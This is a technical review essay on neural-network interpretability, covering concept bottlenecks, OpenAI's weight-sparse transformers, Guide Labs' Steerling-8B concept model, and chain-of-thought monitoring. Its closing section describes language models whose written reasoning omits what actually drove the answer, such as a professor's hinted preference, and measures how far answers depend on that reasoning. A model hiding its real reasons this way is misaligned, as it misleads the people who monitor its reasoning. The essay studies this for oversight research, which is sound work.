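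The definition of benign leakage allows this because neither condition limits how much of the answer may depend on the residuals. In the striped example, a model with a separate class signal meets both conditions perfectly, even though its only named concept explains none of its answers. "Benign" describes how the model behaves under correction, which is a narrower property than being understandable.

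A better automatic test would average out the unnamed activations, as Havasi and colleagues do, and report how often the answer stays the same. If the answer changed for 30% of the photographs, users would at least know that the named concepts fail to account for it that often. A direct test would have people use the 22 scores to predict the hybrid's answers or spot its mistakes.

Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the concern that unnamed activations may carry shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background, calling it legitimate but a problem of neural networks in general. That is a reasonable account of where shortcuts come from, but a bottleneck is attractive partly because it can reduce them. Koh and colleagues' models, for example, coped better than an ordinary network with shuffled backgrounds. A path with 500 unnamed activations could let the model rely on the background again.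 Memorisation is a related problem. In a test with 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the unnamed activations at random during training to stop them from memorising the training images.

Whether such a model is acceptable depends on why someone wanted named concepts. The hybrid would suit a birdwatcher who wants accurate answers and a way to correct them. But a lender that has to prove a refusal did not depend on the applicant's race could not do so with 500 unnamed numbers feeding into the decision, however well the model responds to corrections.

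## Language models with almost all weights set to zero

Naming the concepts in a bottleneck model doesn't make its encoder any easier to read than other deep networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) constrained the network's connections instead of choosing concepts in advance. They trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, hoping that people could follow the few connections that remained.

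### Superposition

Ordinary networks are *dense*, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each neuron, a unit that computes one activation, connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause of these mixed responses is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has activations, so several concepts have to share the same activations.

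Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers, using the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the hidden state is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network can treat negative results as "absent", so the scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But a person who watches only the first number will see it rise for one concept and fall for the two others.

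The connections overlap too. If a weight of 1 links the first number to some answer, the first concept raises that answer's score by 1, as intended, but the second lowers it by 0.5 by accident. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such accidental connections *interference weights*. They suspect these are the main obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, as opposed to its answer to one input.

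Gao and colleagues think of a dense network as a compressed approximation of a much larger network with few connections. They try to train something like the larger network directly.

Dense networks may be easier to understand than this account suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into features.

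### Training with few connections

The models are *transformers*, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons process each token separately. Both kinds of layer read the tokens' hidden states and add their results to those states.

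Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token of Python code, as follows:

1. The optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, takes an ordinary step to lower the loss.
2. In each table of weights, the procedure keeps the weights furthest from zero and sets all the others to zero. A deleted weight can return if a later step makes it large enough.
3. The share of weights that survive starts at 100% and usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

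The models also have mild activation sparsity. At many points in the calculation, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. The one part that stays dense is a table that adjusts the prediction using only the latest token. This table is easy to understand even though it is dense, because it records which tokens tend to follow which.

A neuron with a few dozen connections cannot easily spread a concept over hundreds of channels (the researchers' term for the entries of the hidden state). Training therefore favors keeping each concept in one place, whether or not people have a word for it.

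### Pruning a model to a circuit

To measure how readable a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each channel inside an attention layer, and each place where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. They then trained the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss was 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

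Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training text rather than at zero, which is called *mean ablation*. If a neuron averages 0.3, it outputs 0.3 for every input. It can no longer transmit anything about the current input, but later layers still receive a typical value from it.

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the *edges* (nonzero weights between nodes) in the remaining circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. They accept that this is only a proxy, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand. They also worked through three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They picked these three because they looked simple, so the others are probably harder to understand.

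### Closing a string and counting brackets

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an *attention head*, a part of an attention layer that computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" and a "value" for each token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more that token's value counts in the head's output.

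1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as the key and the second neuron's signal as the value. The query is practically constant, so the head always picks out the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value to the end of the string. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

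The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could have found the circuit by following connections, without starting from a task.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A signal marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. A second head makes the model output two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

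This method can fail on longer lists because it averages over tokens instead of counting brackets. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for every other token. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 20 tokens with no new opening brackets, the nested list's average drops to 0.1, which is below the threshold.

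The researchers correctly predicted from the circuit that the model would close very long nested lists with too few brackets, and that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make it close a flat list with too many. The long lists caused errors in the whole model, not just the pruned circuit, and in dense models of similar ability. Long lists could be difficult for other reasons, but the errors closely followed the strength of the averaged signal.

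The bracket circuit is more complicated than this description. Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand, and their account leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They only partly understand the third circuit, which stores whether a variable is a set or a string.

Labels such as "quote detector" can also leave something out, as the concept names in a leaky bottleneck do. The averaged bracket signal carries information in its strength, so a full explanation has to cover how strong the signal is as well as when it appears. When the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, many tasks still worked, but not all.

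### What sparsity costs

When sparse and dense models had equal loss on general Python code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed total size made the circuits even smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The larger model has more possible places for its connections, and each neuron has fewer connections.

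This improvement with size is the most hopeful result, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. By the researchers' figures, the units built for solid blocks on the H100 chip are about 16 times as fast as everything else on the chip combined. Training also wastes computation on updates to weights that the procedure is about to set to zero.

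Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not eliminate it, because routing each weight individually takes up extra space. They conclude that the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still called this a challenge in November 2026.

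In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. On this view, weight-sparse models are mainly for studying how language models work. The researchers would like to build a series of them, up to the ability of GPT-3 (2020), and look for patterns that also appear in dense models.

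### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model is more useful if it helps people understand a dense model they already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which are simple maps between the two models' activations at each layer. One half of a bridge predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the other half does the reverse. Training also includes mixed runs, in which the calculation starts in one model, passes through a bridge and finishes in the other. The result has to match the dense model's prediction.

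To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they found the channel that represents the type of quotation mark and worked out how its value would change if the mark were single. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

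OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to reduce the compute that sparse models require, which are extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and making training more efficient. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, without training a second model. They replace a dense table of weights W with the product of two sparse tables, A and B, chosen so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on typical inputs. Each unit between A and B then reads from a few numbers and writes to a few others. The replacement was as accurate as those of rival methods that used over 100 times as much data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections.

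The largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion weights, far more than any weight-sparse model, but they replaced only one of its tables. They replaced all the attention and neuron tables only in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019, and had to retrain the nonzero weights to stop errors from accumulating.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A pruned circuit that performs a task may not be how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, and the circuits looked readable. On a third task, the advantage was smaller and appeared in only some of the sparse models. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from and found four problems:

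- **Pruning can find a circuit for nonsense.** Drori invented a task in which sentences about a boy should continue with "is" and sentences about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes got more than 95% right. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.
- **Circuits can omit important steps.** To choose between "he" and "she", the full model used an attention head that focused on the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head gave every token equal weight. It still worked because the remaining nodes were nearly silent except on names.
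- **Nodes can change their meaning.** One node was positive for male names in the full model. After pruning, it was negative for female names instead.
- **Circuits can fail where the model succeeds.** In sentences such as "when Leo went to the shop, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned a model using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. Many of the circuits learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender, which fails when both have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences.

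Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. The circuits did not reliably pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from random other texts. They defended mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is reassuring only if the ablated nodes are chosen at random. Pruning searches for the combination with the lowest loss, so it can find the rare combinations that help, and Drori's nonsense circuit seems to be one of them.

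However, Drori's evidence does not apply directly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but Drori later acknowledged that using the average might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One researcher replied that using zero had generally produced larger circuits in their team's experiments, but found the evidence about nodes changing their roles very clear.

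In another reply, a developer of a method that splits weights into simpler components described similar problems with that method. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can delete a set whose effects cancel out. The developer suggested letting an adversary delete whichever nodes outside the circuit raise the loss most. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of deletions would then fail.

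Drori faults the pruning method but not sparse training. The bracket circuit was also used to correctly predict unexpected errors in the full model, and Drori's circuits lack this support. Such predictions are better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit with a low loss, but the OpenAI paper reports them for only one of its 20 tasks.

### Describing individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by examining one weight at a time in the full model. They set the weight to zero, find where in a large body of text the predictions change most, and ask a language model what these places have in common. The language model writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

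To score a description, they delete the weight everywhere except where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (L_restored − L_normal) / (L_deleted − L_normal),

where L is the loss. Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only in all the other places should achieve almost nothing. A weight counts as interpretable if the first figure is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the description applies to no more than half of the text.

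The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the descriptions, on one new sample, and reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

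Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share a design and training text. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to pass the strictest test, but roughly nine in ten of the sparse model's nonzero weights still failed it. Some of the weights that failed may have a clear role that the functions cannot express, since the functions only check nearby tokens and cannot, for instance, test whether a phrase refers to a person. The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the order of the four models stays the same.

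A description that passes the test identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does. The descriptions can still reveal detail that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Interference weights in a trained model

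If dense networks are compressed versions of sparse ones, it might be possible to remove the interference and recover the sparse network without training a new one. Turner, Wu and Batson tried this with a dense one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, extracted features and predictions.

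The size of a connection is a poor guide to its importance, because some large connections were plainly interference. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" pushes the model towards predicting "utions" next, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model usually outweigh this connection, and when they don't, it makes the prediction worse.

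Turner and colleagues instead measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions. Deleting the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07. But that still leaves about 50 million connections, many times the number of weights in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half of all connections helped the predictions at least slightly, so a better way of choosing which to delete would probably not reduce the number much. The researchers suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might look sparse if described in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech.

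## Language models that predict through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI, wrote its list of concepts before training its model, whereas forcing most of a model's weights to zero leaves the choice of concepts to the training procedure. The company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with 33,732 concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, to predict through them. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in June 2026 and revised in August, the company claims that this kind of training reduces capability only slightly, and that the models become easier to understand as they get larger.

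Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. In training, it learns to restore tokens hidden behind a special mask token. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, starting with the token it is most confident about. Guide Labs chose this design partly because it helps with explanations. Someone can test whether a word in the prompt mattered by masking it, since the model was trained on text with masked words.

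### Labelling the training text

No one could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs used other models:

1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "video-games" or "fishing-techniques".
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 that a language model rated as incoherent, had the model name the others, and merged near-duplicates.
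3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion chunks.

Nearly all the concepts are topics, and 38% of them belong to science. The few that are not topics describe tone, demographic references and matters relevant to AI alignment.

The labels are rather loose. A language model rated the assigned concepts 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Guide Labs counts a 2 as a success because it would rather include a marginal concept than miss one.

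The company also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words with the highest *lift*, which is a word's frequency in chunks with that label divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "telescope" makes up one word in 1,000 in the astronomy chunks and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. Nine people saw only these words, proposed a name and rated how well the words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%.

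Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other participants scored 3.50. Names of similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower, so the raters were not just approving any plausible name.

This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study could have had the same result even if Steerling-8B had learned nothing about the concepts. To check the trained model, Guide Labs took the tokens that each concept's vector makes most likely and had a language model compare them with the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, between "partially represent" and "mostly represent".

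A shorter list of concepts is easier to check. Sun and colleagues (2025) built a concept-bottleneck language model using concepts that ChatGPT wrote for particular collections of reviews and news stories. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the concepts for news stories included world, sport, business and technology. Guide Labs considers the labels high in quality but far too narrow for general text. A label such as "sport" is easy to verify, but it explains little about why the next word is "goal" rather than "match", so the model needs other information to write fluently.

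### Splitting the last hidden state

The concept layer sits between the last of the model's 32 ordinary layers and its output. For each token, it receives a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers and splits it into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each of the 33,732 named concepts has a fixed vector and a score between 0 and 1. The known part, k̂, is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its score. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 further concepts that have no names when training starts. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h. The report describes the unknown concepts as "discovered" by the model. Both û and ε are side channels in the terms of earlier bottleneck research.

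The logit ℓ of a possible token y is the dot product of the hidden state and a list of output weights, W_y, so it splits the same way:

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

If the concept "astronomy" has a score of 0.6 and the dot product of its vector and the weights for "telescope" is 2, the concept adds 1.2 to the logit of "telescope". The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones for each token, so a user has at most 160 contributions to read, plus the residual.

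This sum is exact, as Guide Labs stresses, but only because the residual makes up any difference. An ordinary language model with 33,732 randomly chosen vectors would also have an exact sum, with a very large residual. The three parts always add up to the hidden state that entered the layer, so removing the layer from the finished model would not change its answers unless somebody was editing a concept. Whether the split means anything depends on how training shaped the parts.

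Training adds up four losses:

- **The language-modelling loss** penalises the model for giving a low probability to the hidden tokens.
- **The concept loss** compares the scores with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the procedure first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once, 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, from the scores at the masked tokens. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
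- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unknown part to match h minus the contribution of the correct named concepts.
- **The independence loss** penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, which should keep them from storing the same information. It detects only linear relationships.

Training also randomly deletes part of the residual (10% at first and 30% later) so that the model cannot rely on it too much. To limit leakage, training starts by replacing the predicted concepts with the correct ones, as in an independently trained bottleneck. It gradually stops because a finished model has no correct labels to use. From then on, the language-modelling loss can push extra information into the named scores. None of the report's four interpretability measures checks for this directly.

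### Causal and semantic faithfulness

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines inherent interpretability through five conditions. The first three make an explanation *causally faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what a variable does inside the model:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the calculation that produces the answer.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much the logit will change when somebody changes a variable, to within a set tolerance.
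3. **Validity:** such changes put the model only into states that its training prepared it for.

The other two make it *semantically faithful*, meaning that the human description fits:

4. **Interpretation:** the description of each variable accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the variables together account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports what is left over.

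The distinction is useful because an explanation can predict perfectly what happens when someone changes a variable, even if the variable's name is incomplete. In the report's example of leakage, a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender.

Steerling-8B's unknown concepts have a similar problem. A user can see exactly how much unknown concept 70,412 added to a logit, but the concept has no description. Someone could study it and name it afterwards, which would be the kind of post-hoc explanation that Guide Labs wants to replace. Until someone does, the concept fails the fourth condition, yet Guide Labs counts it towards coverage.

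### How much the named concepts explain

The report's measure of coverage, called *concept contribution*, is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|),

where each term is that part's contribution to the logit. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1.2, the unknown ones 2.5 and the residual 0.3. The measure is 3.7/4.0, or 92.5%, although the named concepts supply only 30%. Ignoring the signs can mislead too. If the named concepts contribute 3, the unknown ones −3 and the residual 0.5, the measure is still about 92%, but the first two cancel out and the whole logit of 0.5 equals the residual.

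Steerling-8B's average was 87.6% before instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 89.3% afterwards. The report's results include only these combined figures. From the 87.6% figure alone, the named concepts' share could be anywhere from zero to 87.6%.

One of the smaller experiments suggests that the unknown concepts supply a substantial share of the concept contribution. To save memory, Guide Labs built all the unknown vectors from the same 256 directions. In a test model with about 1.5 billion weights, this lowered concept contribution from roughly 90% to 80%, and the change affected only the unknown part. The reconstruction loss also trains the unknown concepts for this role, since their target is everything the named concepts leave out.

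Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post that announced the model, reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a small model that the company trained without a residual scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test with four possible answers per question. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Perhaps the residual helps a model learn and becomes less important later, or the benchmarks in the first test do not require the information it carries. Both tests kept the unknown concepts. Removing those as well would show how well the model can predict from named concepts alone.

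Even if named concepts accounted for a large share of a prediction, they would explain only its last step. The layers that compute the concept scores are still hard to follow, as in other concept bottlenecks. The report acknowledges this and describes inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions, not a claim that people can understand the entire model.

For example, if the model completes "17 + 25 =" with "42", the layer might attribute the answer to a concept such as "arithmetic". That concept has one fixed vector, so at a given score it favours "42" over "43" by the same amount in every sum. The information that 42 is the right answer to this sum must therefore come from other concepts, from the residual, or from information hidden in the exact scores. Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe a passage's topic, and a topic seldom explains why the model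 gave a particular answer.

### Steering with a concept's vector

A user can also try to change what the model writes. To steer towards a concept, Guide Labs scales the concept's vector to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden state of every still-masked token, in each layer from a certain depth onwards. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the vector and also lowers only the logits of the tokens that the vector favours. Simply reversing the vector would raise the logits of others, which for a concept about publishing would have promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

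This procedure loses the exactness of the sum. The vector is added below the concept layer and passes through further layers, so a user cannot predict its effect from the contributions. The agreement condition holds exactly only for changes made in the concept layer.

At first, steering did not work well. Guide Labs tried 72 random concepts and had a language model rate each text from 0 to 2, separately for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either one is low.

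| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before extra training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before extra training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After extra training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

For roughly a third of the concepts, the concept's own score stayed near zero no matter how strongly Guide Labs added its vector. The company attributes this to the model's training, which had not included such additions, breaking the validity condition. It then trained the model on 150 billion more tokens, including short phases that rewarded it for responding to an added vector. Steering improved, but only to about the level already achieved by putting a plain description in the prompt. Prompting might also have improved after the extra training, but the report gives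 no later figure for it.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing concepts could correct medical mistakes. The researchers tested Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. In the 200 cases written by a doctor, the model recognised 47 hazards and missed 85. The researchers then overwrote the scores of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. The best of their five settings corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct answers. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29, so the choice of concepts made no detectable difference.

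This is a poor result for a product meant to let users fix behaviour by editing concepts, but the test was not very fair, because the unedited model could hardly tell hazards from harmless cases and so left little for an edited concept to correct. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. If it had flagged 36% of the doctor's cases at random and then done so again, the second round would have corrected about 30 mistakes and spoiled about 30 correct answers, much like the edits to random concepts. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* also notes that Steerling-8B was a base model, without instruction tuning.

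The same researchers had more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model that was already better at the task. They computed the difference between its hidden states for recognised and missed hazards, then added this difference to the hidden states as the model wrote its answers. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. They tested the method on the same cases they used to compute the difference, which probably makes it look better than it is. The difference is a steering direction taken from a finished model, though Guide Labs expects built-in directions to be better for steering.

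### What the layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer reduces capability, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares models with and without it, using both ordinary models that predict the next token and diffusion models. For each of four computing budgets, Guide Labs trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. It then fitted the formula a × Cᵇ to these losses, where C is the amount of computation. A second exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with C.

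| Type of model | Exponent for loss | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 0.528 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 0.621 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 0.632 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 0.686 |

Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 13% with an exponent of −0.060 and by about 15% with −0.070. If these exponents are taken literally, the concept models improve faster and would eventually overtake the others.

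Guide Labs doesn't claim this, and gives a more mundane explanation. The list of concepts is the same size for every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. The smallest concept models do badly because the layer takes up so much of them, and the curve looks steep because this problem shrinks as the models get larger.

Guide Labs describes the change in exponents as a "small, fixed" offset, and its earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls it a "fixed tax". These claims differ because a fixed tax would be a constant amount of extra loss or computation, while a fixed difference between exponents produces a gap that changes as computation increases. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly with model size, but they don't establish how large the penalty is for a big model.

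The comparisons within each pair are otherwise well controlled. The models share their training text, design and optimizer settings, and the computing budgets include the concept layer's computation. The budgets exclude the labelling, but that would add only about 2% to the computation for Steerling-8B. This rough estimate assumes that the labelling model, which has 0.6 billion weights, processes 1.5 trillion tokens at two operations per weight per token.

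The main weakness is the size of the extrapolation to Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget for the concept models. The better of two formulas fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72 for such a large extrapolation. But there is no comparable 8-billion-weight model without the concept layer, so it is unknown what loss the same text and computation would have produced without it.

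The claim that larger models are easier to understand rests on four measures, all of which improved with computation: concept loss, independence loss, concept contribution, and the match between concept names and favoured tokens. Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk, as with the bird attributes. In Guide Labs' check, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A program that ignored the text and gave each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of 8/33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. A figure in the release post is more informative. When Guide Labs compared a text that contained a concept with one that did not, the model gave the first a higher score 96.2% of the time. The independence loss rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, so the known and unknown parts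 overlap more in the version made for users.

Guide Labs also compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests for the base models and on six tests, some of them different, for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
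| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 11% below the average of the other six models, which roughly fits the company's claim of being within 10%. It scores 23% below OLMo 2, the best of the six. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B scores about 26% below the average of the five other models, a much larger gap that the company does not mention in its claim.

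Neither gap measures how much the concept layer lowers Steerling-8B's scores. The models differ in their training text, design and computation, and Guide Labs took the other models' scores from published reports instead of testing those models itself. Some of Steerling-8B's shortfall has known causes unrelated to concepts. Its original training text contained little mathematics and code, and during the second half of that training, a schedule that masked too many tokens lowered its results on a test of general knowledge. LLaDA is also a diffusion model, but it was trained with far more computation, which alone could explain its ten-point lead.

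## Written reasoning as a human-readable channel

Guide Labs had to add a layer to make its model predict through named concepts. Most leading language models already do part of their calculation in human language, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them.

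In an ordinary transformer, the calculation for each token runs through the layers once, from first to last. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token, so when a calculation is too long for one pass, the model has to write intermediate results into the text. The text can hold much less information than the hidden states. A token chosen from 100,000 options carries at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers could carry 4,096 bits even if each number held only one reliable bit. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to argue that putting reasoning into words loses information.

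The constraint is only partial, because opaque layers still compute every word. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) measures the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through something people can read. For Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary model from Google, the paper's upper bound is about 21,000 operations, which leaves plenty of room for work that never appears in the text.

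### Readability, dependence and disclosure

A chain of thought can be readable even if the answer does not depend on it. A model that has memorised 17 × 24 may write out the multiplication steps but would also answer 408 without them. An answer can also depend on a chain of thought that omits something important. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option C. The model argues for C without mentioning the professor and bases its answer on that argument, but it would have argued for B if the prompt had not included the professor's opinion.

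Readability is the easiest of these properties to check because people can read the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer, and treats faithfulness as a separate matter. Text can also carry information that its readers miss, much as a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't describe.

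### Cutting and editing the text

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

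Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. They stopped the reasoning at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: making the model answer immediately, applying a probe to its activations, and asking another language model which answer, if any, the text had indicated so far. The table shows the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the other language model's accuracy improved as the text went on. A value near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

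| Model | General knowledge | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

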